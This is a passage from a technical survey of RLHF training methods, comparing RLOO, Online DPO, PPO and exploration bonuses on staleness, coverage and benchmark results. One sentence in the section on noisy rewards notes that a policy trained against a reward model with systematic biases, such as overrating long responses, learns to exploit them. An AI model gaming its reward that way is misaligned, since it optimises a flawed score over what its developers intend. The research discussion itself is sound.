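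Differences among the refreshed runs are mostly too small to interpret. The standard errors on MATH-500 are 1.1 to 1.3 points, and they cover only the randomness of the test answers. Training is also random, which may be why refreshing every 5 updates gave a lower AlpacaEval score than refreshing every 10.

For everyday requests, part of the 30-point gap may come from repetition rather than the age of the stored responses. Lanchantin and colleagues used only 1,000 prompts and trained for 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes through the prompts. An offline run would reuse the same pairs on each pass, while an online run gets new responses. Repetition is a less likely explanation for the maths result, because those runs drew on more than 250,000 problems.

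Training on everyday requests also seems to tolerate less delay. With those settings, refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use. One pass through the prompt set took only 32 updates, so the model would have gone through it about three times between refreshes.

As Lanchantin and colleagues write it, GRPO omits both of its usual divisions, as Dr. GRPO does, so its update is a multiple of RLOO's apart from the KL term. But they ran it only with fresh responses, because they found no proof that GRPO's loss is sound on older ones. Their results therefore show that DPO tolerates a delay, but not whether RLOO does.

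### A staleness sweep on summaries

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, compared how several methods, including a version of RLOO, perform as the responses they train on get older. They trained Pythia models with 410 million parameters to summarise forum posts. They used a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to relabel the stored preferences. They then trained a smaller reward model on those labels to guide the policy, and used the larger one to measure how often the final summaries beat human-written ones.

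Every run had 256 updates, each on a mini-batch of 512 samples. The runs differed only in N, the number of mini-batches the policy generated at a time. With N = 1, the policy generates a new mini-batch before every update. With N = 64, it generates 64 mini-batches and takes 64 updates before generating again, so the run has only four rounds of generation. The first update of each round uses fresh responses, and the last uses responses the policy generated 63 updates earlier.

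PPO did best at N = 1 and almost as well at N = 2, then got steadily worse as N increased. But when Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted its win rate against its distance from the starting model, the points for every N lay on roughly the same curve. Older responses slowed PPO's progress but didn't make it drift further for the same win rate, so a longer run might have caught up. Fully offline training looks worse, since Tang and colleagues found that it had lower win rates at the same distance.

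### What goes wrong when RLOO uses old responses

The proof that RLOO's gradient is right on average assumes that the current policy wrote the responses. The toy model from earlier, with rewards of 11 for A and 10 for B, shows what happens otherwise. Suppose it samples a batch while both have a probability of 50%, then takes several updates on that batch, after which A has a probability of 80%. At this point, ∇log π is +0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. Without a KL penalty, the next update has these averages:

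| Estimator | Average update |
|---|---|
| RLOO or REINFORCE, fresh samples | 0.16 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline, old samples | −2.9 |
| RLOO with k = 2, old samples | 0.25 |
| RLOO with k = 2, old samples with importance weights | 0.16 |

Without a baseline, the update has the wrong direction. The old batch contains far more copies of B than the current policy would produce, and each copy raises B's probability because its reward is positive. The leave-one-out baseline corrects the direction, but the update is 56% too large.

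Importance weights correct the rest. Each response's term in the gradient is multiplied by the ratio

ρ = π(y|x) / π_old(y|x)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the response. For any quantity f(y), averaging ρ · f over the old policy gives

Σ π_old(y|x) · ( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) · f(y) = Σ π(y|x) · f(y)

which is the average of f over the current policy. In the example, ρ is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The baseline stays harmless, because the average of ρ · ∇log π over old responses is still zero.

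Weighting old responses adds noise, because small changes in token probabilities multiply over a whole response. Suppose each token's log-probability has changed independently by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then 1,000 weighted old responses are worth about 780 fresh ones if each response is 100 tokens long, but only about 80 if each is 1,000 tokens long.

PPO avoids most of this noise by giving each token only its own ratio. This corrects for the choice of that token, but not for the text before it, which also came from the old policy. Lanchantin and colleagues add that the theory behind PPO's ratios assumes a separate advantage for each token, while GRPO uses one for the whole response. The same objection applies to RLOO. A developer can therefore choose either a noisy ratio that is right on average or a steadier one that is biased.

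### Clipping, and a penalty that goes stale

Clipping further reduces the harm from old responses. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, both responses in the example have already moved too far, A upwards and B downwards, so neither affects the next update. This stops the batch from pushing the policy further in the same direction, but it also biases the gradient.

Clipping doesn't limit updates that pull the policy back toward the one that sampled the responses. If a response with a negative advantage has become five times as probable since sampling, it keeps its weight of five, and a few such responses can dominate a batch.

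Neither remedy updates the KL penalty, which RLOO includes in the reward when it scores the responses. Suppose that β = 1 and that the reference model gives A and B equal probability. The optimal probability of A is then 73%, so a policy at 80% has overshot. Fresh samples would give an average update of −0.06, which lowers the probability of A. The old samples have a penalty of zero because the policy still matched the reference model when it generated them. With importance weights, they still give an average update of +0.16. Adding clipping reduces that update to zero.

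DPO recomputes both log-ratios at every update. If labels are drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, the same old pairs would move the policy back towards 73% on average. With hard labels, they would keep pushing it upwards, but more weakly as the margin grows. RLOO could also recompute its penalty at every update with almost no extra computation, because training already calculates the current log-probabilities.

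### Proximal RLOO

Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced Proximal RLOO, which combines the leave-one-out advantage with importance weights for whole responses and PPO's clipping. TRL's current RLOO trainer does the same for reused batches.

Noukhovitch and colleagues developed Proximal RLOO partly to settle a disagreement with Flet-Berliac and colleagues, who had argued that their contrastive loss, a close relative of RLOO, already works on old responses. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that the gradient of this loss doesn't contain π_old. The loss divides the policy's probability by the old one inside a logarithm, so the old probability becomes an additive constant and disappears on differentiation. In their test, performance with the contrastive loss fell to zero at N = 16, while Proximal RLOO kept learning.

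The result is good evidence that RLOO needs a correction when its responses are old, but weaker evidence against the contrastive loss. The proof for that loss holds without π_old, but only if the code recomputes the KL penalty at every update. If the tested version kept the penalty from the time of sampling, the proof didn't apply to it.

### Why Online DPO lost the least

In the main comparison, PPO and even Proximal RLOO lost much of their performance as N increased, while Online DPO lost the least. At N = 4, Online DPO reached a higher win rate than the others while staying closer to the starting model, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

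Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether Online DPO has an advantage simply because it samples two summaries per prompt by training a Best-of-2 model, which also samples two summaries but only imitates the better one. The Best-of-2 model's performance fell with old responses, so they suggest that Online DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one.

Contrasting two responses can't fully explain why RLOO lost far more performance than Online DPO, because RLOO contrasted two responses as well. The main text of *Asynchronous RLHF* reports one sample per prompt for RLOO, but the appendix reports two, and a leave-one-out baseline needs at least two. With two samples, RLOO's update points in the same direction as Online DPO's.

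The remaining differences are in the weights. Online DPO's weight can't exceed β, it shrinks as the policy learns a pair, and it doesn't depend on a noisy ratio between the old and new policies. Any of these could explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

The two Best-of-2 experiments also seem to disagree. Tang and colleagues found that Best-of-2 coped with shuffled data better than the contrastive loss did, while Noukhovitch and colleagues found that it coped worse with delays. But the shuffled dataset included responses from every stage of a successful online run, so a model that imitated the winners had excellent summaries to copy. In the staleness sweep, the model could copy only what it had written a few dozen updates earlier.

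Larger policies lost less performance when trained on old responses. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the Online DPO sweep with policies of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. At 2.8 billion, even the run with N = 64 ended close to the best one. A larger reward model reduced the drift needed to reach a given win rate, but it didn't make training more robust to delay. The 8-billion-parameter maths runs by Lanchantin and colleagues also suggest that larger policies tolerate older responses, since DPO lost no performance with a refresh every 100 updates.

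### Generating and training at the same time

If responses can be one update old, generation and training can run at the same time. In the asynchronous setup of Noukhovitch and colleagues, some processors generate responses with the current model while the others train on the previous batch. After each step, the trainer sends the new parameters to the generator and receives the new responses.

They tested this on a chatbot, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with Online DPO on eight H100 processors, one for generation and seven for training. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written answers:

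| Training | Win rate against human answers |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 31.8% |
| Online DPO, taking turns | 57.2% |
| Online DPO, asynchronous | 57.2% |

Noukhovitch and colleagues describe the asynchronous run as 38% faster, but they give two sets of times. A drop from 230 to 142 minutes is 38% less time, while a drop from 213 to 154 minutes is 38% more speed but only 28% less time. Their timings for individual steps support the second set. When generation and training took turns, each step took 54 seconds, with 21 for generation and 33 for training. Running both at once should have cut the step to 33 seconds, but it took about 39 because the two processes slowed each other down and had to exchange parameters.

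PPO's win rate also stayed about the same in this test, at 53.0% when generation and training took turns and 52.6% when they ran asynchronously. Its speedup was smaller, from 507 minutes to 446, probably because training the critic takes up so much of each step that there is less waiting to remove.

The speedup was largest on grade-school maths problems, where a 1-billion-parameter model was trained with Online DPO. Asynchronous training took 129 minutes, and the model solved 52.6% of the test problems. Alternating between generation and training took 218 minutes, and the model solved 52.2%. Generation and training took about 12 and 13 seconds per step, so running them simultaneously could save nearly half the time. The saving would have been small if one had taken ten times as long as the other.

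The earlier summarisation runs showed a 25% gain with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, but some of that gain came from better software, because the synchronous run generated its text with a slower library. Noukhovitch and colleagues also concede that well-optimised synchronous systems would probably beat their set-up. Developers nonetheless added the one-step version of the method to the Open Instruct library and used it for Tülu 3, a family of open models.

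### Using the idle time

Generation and training rarely take equally long, so one set of processors usually has to wait. When generation is slower, the trainer can make two or three updates on each batch. In summarization, the extra updates gave the two smaller models a higher win rate for the same number of responses, but also moved them further from the starting model.

When training is slower than generation, the generator can write four responses per prompt instead of two, and Online DPO can train on the best and worst of them. This roughly doubled the average reward gap within a pair. Noukhovitch and colleagues then halved both the learning rate and the number of steps, and reached about the same win rate as synchronous training 2.5 times as fast. Again the models drifted further from where they started, although the difference was smaller for larger models.

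These asynchronous runs used Online DPO and PPO, so they don't show how well RLOO works with delayed responses. A delay of one update should cause little trouble, because the importance weights stay close to 1. Responses of thousands of tokens are harder to handle, because they take longer to generate, delays are likely to grow and the weights become noisier. The longest responses in these experiments had about 1,000 tokens.

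## Does sampling from the current model count as exploration?

Sampling from the current model is a weak form of exploration. The responses vary by chance, but those the model rarely writes rarely get scored. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) calls this passive exploration, and plain Online DPO and RLOO explore only in this way. Deliberate exploration adds a reward for responses unlike those already scored.

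Suppose the model gives a good response to some prompt with probability 0.01. The chance that at least one appears depends on how many responses the developer samples:

| Responses sampled | Chance of at least one good response |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.039 |
| 64 | 0.474 |

If none of the sampled responses solves the problem, a checker gives them all the same score, so neither online DPO nor RLOO teaches the model anything about solving it. A reward model usually gives the failed responses different scores, and both methods then train the model on those differences.

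Training on samples that don't include a rare good response can make it even rarer. In a toy model with three possible responses, each response has an adjustable number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. The good response has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one 66% and a bad one 33%. If the model samples the mediocre and the bad response, both RLOO and Online DPO raise the mediocre one's logit, lower the bad one's by the same amount and leave the good one's unchanged. After both logits have moved by 1, the probabilities are 93% for the mediocre response, 6% for the bad one and 0.5% for the good one. The model now needs about 190 samples on average to produce the good response, up from 100.

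Raising the sampling temperature is a blunt way to explore because it affects every token. Going from a temperature of 1 to 1.5 raises a token with a 1% chance against a single alternative to 4.5%. But if the right token normally has a 99% chance at each step, the same change cuts the chance of a 60-token response with no wrong tokens from 55% to 6%.

### Why a small KL penalty makes the search harder

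How much a rare response matters depends on β. Suppose the reference model produces a response with a reward of 1 once in 1,000 samples, and every other response has a reward of 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces it 0.27% of the time, so failing to sample it during training matters little. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy produces it more than 99.999% of the time, but at the start of training the model still produces it only once in 1,000 samples.

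Xie and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a case with only two possible responses where, with at least some fixed probability, every policy Online DPO produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best achievable objective by at least 1/8. Each round uses one labelled pair. The bound is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

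This is a worst case, because the proof uses a reference model chosen to make the better response very rare. The version of Online DPO in the proof also refits the policy to all the pairs collected so far, instead of taking one gradient step on the newest. The same bound holds for iterative and offline DPO. The proof doesn't cover RLOO, but RLOO can't reinforce a response it has never sampled either.

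### What the data must cover

Coverage theory concerns which responses the training data must contain for a method to find a good policy. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study the case where the reference model generated the stored response pairs. They measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant C for every policy and every response.

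This condition is very hard to meet for text. One possible policy always writes the rarest response, so C must be at least 1 divided by that response's reference probability. In the earlier example, even the response made of the most likely tokens appeared only once in 20 trillion samples, so C would be above 20 trillion.

With global coverage, offline DPO falls short of the best objective value by at most about C · √ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implicit reward on the stored responses. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage. Suppose the reference model gives 50% to each of two equally good responses and 0% to a third. A policy that gives the first two 45% each and the third 10% has the same DPO loss as the optimal policy, because both have a margin of zero on every stored pair. But the first policy's KL divergence from the reference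 model is infinite, because it gives 10% to a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite. It could still be very large, and a bound that contains a factor of 20 trillion is too loose to be useful.

Online reinforcement learning needs less coverage because it samples from the policy itself. In the example, one sample in ten would be the third response, and the KL penalty would lower its probability. Song and colleagues show that if a reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference policy. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. The stored data then have to cover only the policies within that limit, a condition the paper calls local coverage.

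The separation holds only under certain assumptions. The ratio can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is limited, so Song and colleagues have to assume that it is reasonably small. Their proof also assumes access to the exact maximiser of the learned reward. They count the REINFORCE methods of Ahmadian and colleagues in this online class, but the theorem applies to RLOO only if training has found that maximiser. The theorem shows that a reward model trained on limited data can be good enough, but it does not establish whether sampling will find the responses that the model scores highly. Song and colleagues leave methods that label fresh pairs, such as Online DPO, to future work.

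HyPO isolates one benefit of fresh samples. It runs DPO on stored pairs and also samples unlabelled responses from the current policy, but only to estimate and reduce the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. On forum summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with HyPO had a GPT-4 win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, against 44.4% and 69 for offline DPO. HyPO gets no feedback on its new responses, so it can't have learned that any of them were good. Some of the advantage of online training may likewise come from keeping the policy close to the reference model rather than from discovering better responses.

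### Reaching responses nobody sampled

A neural network can also raise the probability of a good response it has never sampled, because responses share parameters. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three equally likely responses that have the feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The logit of each response is a weighted sum of its features.

Suppose three responses start out equally likely, and every training pair compares the first two, with the second always winning. A DPO step lowers the weight on the first feature and raises the weight on the second. By the time the first response's logit has fallen by 1, the second's is unchanged and the third's has risen by 1. The first response's probability is now 9%. The preferred response has dropped from 33% to 24%, and the third response, which appeared in no pair, has risen to 67%.

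Offline DPO has made the third response the most likely one without any exploration. If the trend in the features continues, that response is also the best of all. If it doesn't, the response is bad, and online feedback would soon correct the mistake. Passive exploration is therefore good at testing responses that the network's generalisation has made likely, but much worse at finding good responses that it has left unlikely.

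### Which pairs teach fastest

The choice of pairs also affects how fast Online DPO converges for the responses it does sample. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) analyses a policy with a separate logit for each response, rewards between 0 and 1, and Bradley–Terry labels. It assumes exact gradients, as if each update averaged over every possible pair. It measures error as the difference between a pair's reward gap and its margin. This difference is zero for every pair at the optimum.

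If both responses come from a uniform distribution, the error after T updates is at most 0.588^T. With the best sampler that doesn't need to know the rewards, it is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five updates, these limits are about 0.07 for the uniform sampler and 0.0000002 for the other. Shi and colleagues show that the uniform sampler is slower by giving a three-response example in which its error can shrink only by a roughly constant factor per update.

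The difference comes from the slope of σ. DPO's average step depends on σ(reward gap) − σ(margin), which near the optimum is about the error times the slope of σ at the reward gap. That slope is 0.25 for a gap of 0 and 0.197 for a gap of 1, so updates correct widely separated pairs more slowly. Sampling each pair in proportion to 1/slope makes the updates correct all pairs at about the same rate. A suitable learning rate can then remove all of the error except a remainder proportional to its square.

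For a reward gap z, 1 divided by the slope equals

2 + exp(z) + exp(−z)

and this tells us how to build the sampler. The constant 2 comes from pairs drawn uniformly. The exponentials come from pairs in which one response is drawn with a bias towards high reward and the other with a bias towards low reward. When the true reward is unknown, Shi and colleagues use the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, in its place.

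They place plain Online DPO in the slower class with uniform sampling. This is an analogy rather than a theorem, since it treats the policy's own distribution as if it were uniform. By the same analogy, Lanchantin and colleagues' rule of pairing the best and worst of several responses resembles the biased part of the faster sampler, which is another reason to use it.

For language models, the method draws some pairs from the current policy as usual. In the other pairs, one response comes from a distribution that exaggerates the changes made by training, and the other from a distribution halfway between the current policy and the reference model. A response whose probability has doubled since training began gets about 1.4 times its current weight in the first distribution and 0.7 times in the second, before rescaling. Combining the token logits of the current and reference models approximates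 both distributions.

After three rounds, this sampler's win rate against the reference model was 80.7% on held-out prompts from a safety dataset, compared with 78.3% for sampling both responses from the current policy. On general prompts, the figures were 84.4% and 83.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The reward model used to label the training pairs was also used to judge these wins, so some of the gain may reflect its quirks.

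The theory doesn't help with a good response that has a probability of 0.01, because an exact gradient includes every pair, however rare, while a real batch includes only the pairs the model happened to write. Shi and colleagues prove that, with noisy gradients, versions of their samplers quickly reduce the error to about the noise level. They leave open the corresponding question for uniform sampling.

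### XPO: a bonus for leaving familiar ground

Xie and colleagues' remedy for passive exploration, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes another, ỹ. After labelling the pair, XPO minimises

DPO loss on all pairs so far + α · Σ log π(ỹ|x)

where the sum runs over the reference model's responses. Lowering the second term makes those responses less likely, which forces probability onto others.

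The earlier example with three responses shows why this helps. Suppose the reference model gives 49.5% to each of the two familiar responses and 1% to the third. Moving to 45%, 45% and 10% doesn't change the DPO loss on pairs of the familiar responses, but it lowers the bonus term. The second policy therefore has a lower XPO loss, and the third response becomes ten times as likely to appear in the next round. If that response turns out to be bad, training on its label lowers its probability again. The offline DPO loss allows the same kind of shift, which can ruin the model because no new labels arrive to correct it.

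Reinforcement learning theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner acts as if untested options are as good as the evidence allows, so it tries them and either finds that they are good or gets evidence that they aren't.

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO gets within ε of the best objective value after a number of rounds proportional to C_cov/ε², ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the rewards. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rounds. The bound has no factor of exp(1/β). C_cov measures how well the best distribution of responses could cover all the policies under consideration, whereas offline theory depends on how well the reference model covers them. In the two-response case where Online DPO fails, C_cov is at most 2, because a fifty-fifty distribution covers every policy to within a factor of 2.

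The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, limits on the log-ratios and a set of policies that includes the optimum. It also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the new loss, which isn't convex and probably becomes harder to minimise as β shrinks. C_cov could be enormous for free-form text. The bound also grows with exp(2R), where R is the range of the rewards, and exp(2R) is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5.

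In what they call a proof-of-concept experiment, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched DPO variants with passive or heuristic exploration while using significantly less preference data. This result is encouraging but preliminary, and the evidence is much weaker than the theory might suggest.

### SELM: nearly the same bonus, tested on chat

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, arrived at a similar term from another direction. They began with a reward model that should fit the labels and also give a high score to the best response it can imagine. Rewriting that reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, gives the loss

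DPO loss + αβ · E[ log π(y|x) ]

where the average is over the reference model's responses. Their method, SELM, replaces the reference model with the latest policy after each round. From the second round on, the bonus therefore pushes the model away from what it wrote in the previous round.

Their guarantee is that regret, the total shortfall from the optimal policy over T rounds, grows in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round falls towards zero. This applies to a theoretical version of the algorithm that differs from the one they tested. The proof follows Xie and colleagues' technique and needs similar assumptions.

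In the tests, the model wrote one response to each prompt, and a small ranking model compared it with two responses already in the dataset. The best and worst of the three formed the training pair, so some pairs could contain no fresh response. The baseline was iterative DPO on pairs built the same way, so it isn't plain Online DPO.

### COPO: counting what the model has tried

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, reward novelty more directly. Their method, COPO, minimises

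DPO loss − α · E[ 1/√(N(x, y) + λ) ]

where the average is over the current policy's responses and N(x, y) is the number of times that response y to prompt x has appeared in the data. With λ = 1, the bonus before scaling by α is 1 for a new response, 0.5 for one that has appeared three times and 0.1 for one that has appeared 99 times.

Exact counts don't help with text because almost every response is new. COPO estimates counts with a small network that takes the language model's internal summary of the prompt and response as input, so similar responses share a count. Each time a response occurs, the network is trained to predict a new list of random labels, each +1 or −1. If a response has appeared m times, the best prediction for each position in the list is the average of the m labels at that position. The square of that average is 1/m in expectation, so a large output indicates a rare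 response.

Bai and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly as √T if the reward is a linear function of known, fixed features. Their bonus reduces to simple counts only when each prompt-response pair has its own entry in a table. The tested algorithm meets neither condition, so the theory motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

They used the same dataset, ranking model and number of rounds as Zhang and colleagues. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

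| Starting model and round | Iterative DPO | SELM | COPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, round 1 | 20.53 | 20.52 | 26.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, round 3 | 22.19 | 24.25 | 26.91 |
| Llama-3-8B, round 1 | 30.89 | 31.09 | 33.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, round 3 | 33.17 | 34.67 | 35.54 |

By round 3, SELM leads iterative DPO by 1.5 to 2.1 points and COPO leads it by 2.4 to 4.7. The 16-point gain that Zhang and colleagues highlight for Zephyr is relative to the supervised starting model, and iterative DPO achieves 14 of those points without a bonus.

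The timing of the gains is better evidence about exploration than their size. In round 1, all three methods train on responses from the same starting model, so a bonus can't yet have led to better data. SELM has almost no lead after round 1 and gains one later, as expected if exploration helps. COPO already has its full lead after round 1, and the lead then shrinks. Either its bonus improved the policy in some other way, or the experiments differed in some detail. The second is hard to rule out because Bai and colleagues' figures for DPO and SELM match Zhang and colleagues' to the last digit, which suggests that Bai and colleagues reused the published results instead of rerunning the baselines.

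COPO's final win rate on Llama also depended on the strength of the bonus, α. It was 33.76% with α set to 0.01, 35.54% at 0.1 and 34.82% at 0.5. The table above gives the best of these, chosen on the same benchmark. Responses from the Zephyr model became longer in the last round, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages length, since lengthening a response is an easy way to make it novel.

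None of these three papers tests a bonus with RLOO. Adding one would be simple because RLOO can use any number as a reward. A count-based bonus would raise the advantage of the more unusual responses in each group, but it would still affect only responses that the model had sampled.

### Borrowing responses from elsewhere

Stored responses from other models or people can also supply text that the policy would rarely write. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, argue that a model's own responses often lack diversity, and they combine these responses with stored pairs. A small network takes as input how well the policy already ranks the stored pair for each prompt. The worse the ranking, the more likely the method is to generate fresh responses to that prompt, and the more weight those responses get in training.

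Yang and colleagues report better results than existing methods on three chat benchmarks, with 42% fewer online annotations. The method needs fewer annotations because it chooses prompts well, but the model still samples responses to each prompt passively.

### New solutions, or known ones more often?

Researchers who train models on maths and code disagree about whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions or mainly makes known ones more likely. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only concentrates probability on solutions the model already found often, pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls for large k.

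Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 99% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. Its average pass@1 has risen from 31% to 50%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from 96% to 61%, because the chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts has dropped from 92% to 23%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but worse when both had many. The comparison of training algorithms included RLOO, which behaved much like the others, but not Online DPO, so the result is direct evidence only about RLOO.

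One objection is that pass@k rewards lucky guesses when k is large. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses include it 23% of the time. Another is that the training runs may have been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model got wrong in every attempt. They used a modified form of GRPO, with measures to keep the model's responses varied, so their result doesn't show that plain RLOO or Online DPO would do the same.

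## Which method gives better models, and at what cost?

RLOO and Online DPO have both beaten PPO in published tests, and both need much less memory. It is hard to say how much better they are, because the PPO runs in those tests were often weak. The few direct comparisons of RLOO with Online DPO show a clearer difference in training time than in quality.

### RLOO against PPO, DPO and RAFT

The main evidence for RLOO comes from Ahmadian and colleagues. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise forum posts and to answer as an assistant, and Llama-7B on the assistant task only. They compared RLOO with PPO, offline DPO and RAFT (Reward Ranked Fine-Tuning), which samples k responses and trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring one. For each model and task, every method that needed a reward model used the same one.

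GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses to 1,000 test prompts with responses from the dataset. These are the win rates, in percent:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
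| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a difference of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. It beat offline DPO by 11 points on summaries, but by only 4.7 and 2.2 points in the two dialogue comparisons. Four samples were not reliably better than two. They raised the win rate by 3.7 points on summaries but lowered it by 3.9 points on dialogue with Pythia.

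RLOO used its samples more efficiently than RAFT. RLOO with two samples had a higher win rate than RAFT with four in two of the three comparisons, and was 1.1 points behind in the third. RAFT discards every response except the best, whereas RLOO also learns from the worse ones.

All these figures depend on GPT-4's judgement, which Ahmadian and colleagues did not check against human ratings. For dialogue, they asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful, although the dataset also contains human comparisons about harmlessness. They also didn't test Online DPO. Their DPO runs used stored pairs, so we can't tell whether RLOO's lead comes from its loss function or its fresh responses.

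### Noisy rewards and a stronger KL penalty

Ahmadian and colleagues also tested RLOO and RAFT with an unreliable scorer by adding random noise to the rewards, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5. The noise lowered the reward that both methods reached, but RAFT's fell far more than RLOO's at standard deviations of 3 and 5.

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the true rewards of two responses differ by 1, and each score has its own noise:

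| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that the better response scores higher | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 76% | 1 |
| 3 | 59% | 1 |
| 5 | 56% | 1 |

RAFT trains the model at full strength on the higher-scoring response, so at the highest noise level it trains on the worse response 44% of the time. The noise makes RLOO's individual updates much more variable but doesn't change the average update, because the noise averages to zero.

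Online DPO with hard labels would also get 44% of its labels wrong. But a wrong label can do only limited damage, while noise can make RLOO's reward gap very large. At a noise level of 5, the reward gap has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 7.1, a ratio of 0.14. Labels counted as +1 or −1 have an average of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.99, a ratio of 0.11. Online DPO would therefore have only about 20% less signal relative to its noise, so RAFT's result shouldn't be taken as a warning about Online DPO.

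Independent noise is also the easiest kind of error to average out. A real reward model's errors tend to be systematic. It might overrate long responses every time, for example, and a model trained with RLOO would learn to exploit that. Ahmadian and colleagues left this problem, known as reward over-optimisation, to future work.

They also varied β, the strength of the KL penalty, on the Pythia dialogue task, with two samples per prompt. At β = 0.1, RLOO and RAFT ended equally far from the reference model, but RLOO earned a higher reward. At β = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RLOO earned a higher reward and also stayed closer to the reference model.

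In RAFT, the penalty only affects which response ranks first. If two responses have rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 after the penalty, their advantages in RLOO are +0.02 and −0.02, so RLOO hardly changes the model. RAFT imitates the 0.51 response as strongly as it would if the gap were 10 points.

### How strong was the PPO baseline?

PPO's 32.0% on the Llama dialogue task is so low that it suggests a failed run. The lengths of the responses support this:

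| Method | Average length in tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 32.0% |
| Token-level policy gradient | 39.1 | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 47.2 | 55.3% |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 52.8 | 58.4% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 58.6 | 62.2% |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 60.6 | 64.1% |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 62.4 | 63.3% |
| Offline DPO | 104.4 | 61.9% |

A response of 16.5 tokens is about a dozen words, which is rarely enough to answer a request for help. The win rate rises with every increase in length up to about 60 tokens. Better training may have produced longer answers, or GPT-4 may have preferred answers because they were longer, and the table doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, much of PPO's deficit on this task is associated with its very short responses.

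The same experiments included a better version of PPO, the token-level policy gradient, which sets λ to 1 and removes clipping and the probability ratio. RLOO with four samples beat it by 7.5, 7.3 and 11.8 points, which are still solid leads but much smaller than 32 points.

RLOO also had more data. Ahmadian and colleagues trained it with two and four samples per prompt for the same number of steps, so RLOO with k = 4 learned from twice as many responses as with k = 2, and presumably four times as many as PPO. The fairest test of PPO's extra components is therefore a comparison with REINFORCE using one sample and a moving-average baseline, which beat PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried three learning rates for RLOO but only two for PPO.

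Other researchers have had more success with PPO on the summarisation task. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a close reproduction of OpenAI's original summarisation work, using Pythia models of several sizes. In the REBEL experiments by Gao and colleagues, PPO reached 67.4% with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, almost exactly what Ahmadian and colleagues got from a model more than twice as large. The two teams may have set up GPT-4 differently, so the comparison is rough.

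PPO can look very bad when its settings are wrong. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started with a basic version and added three improvements one at a time. The first rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard range. The next uses larger batches than the original 64, and the last lets the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of staying frozen. They trained Llama2-7B on dialogue and CodeLlama-34B on programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed its tests:

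| Version | Dialogue reward | Introductory problems solved | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
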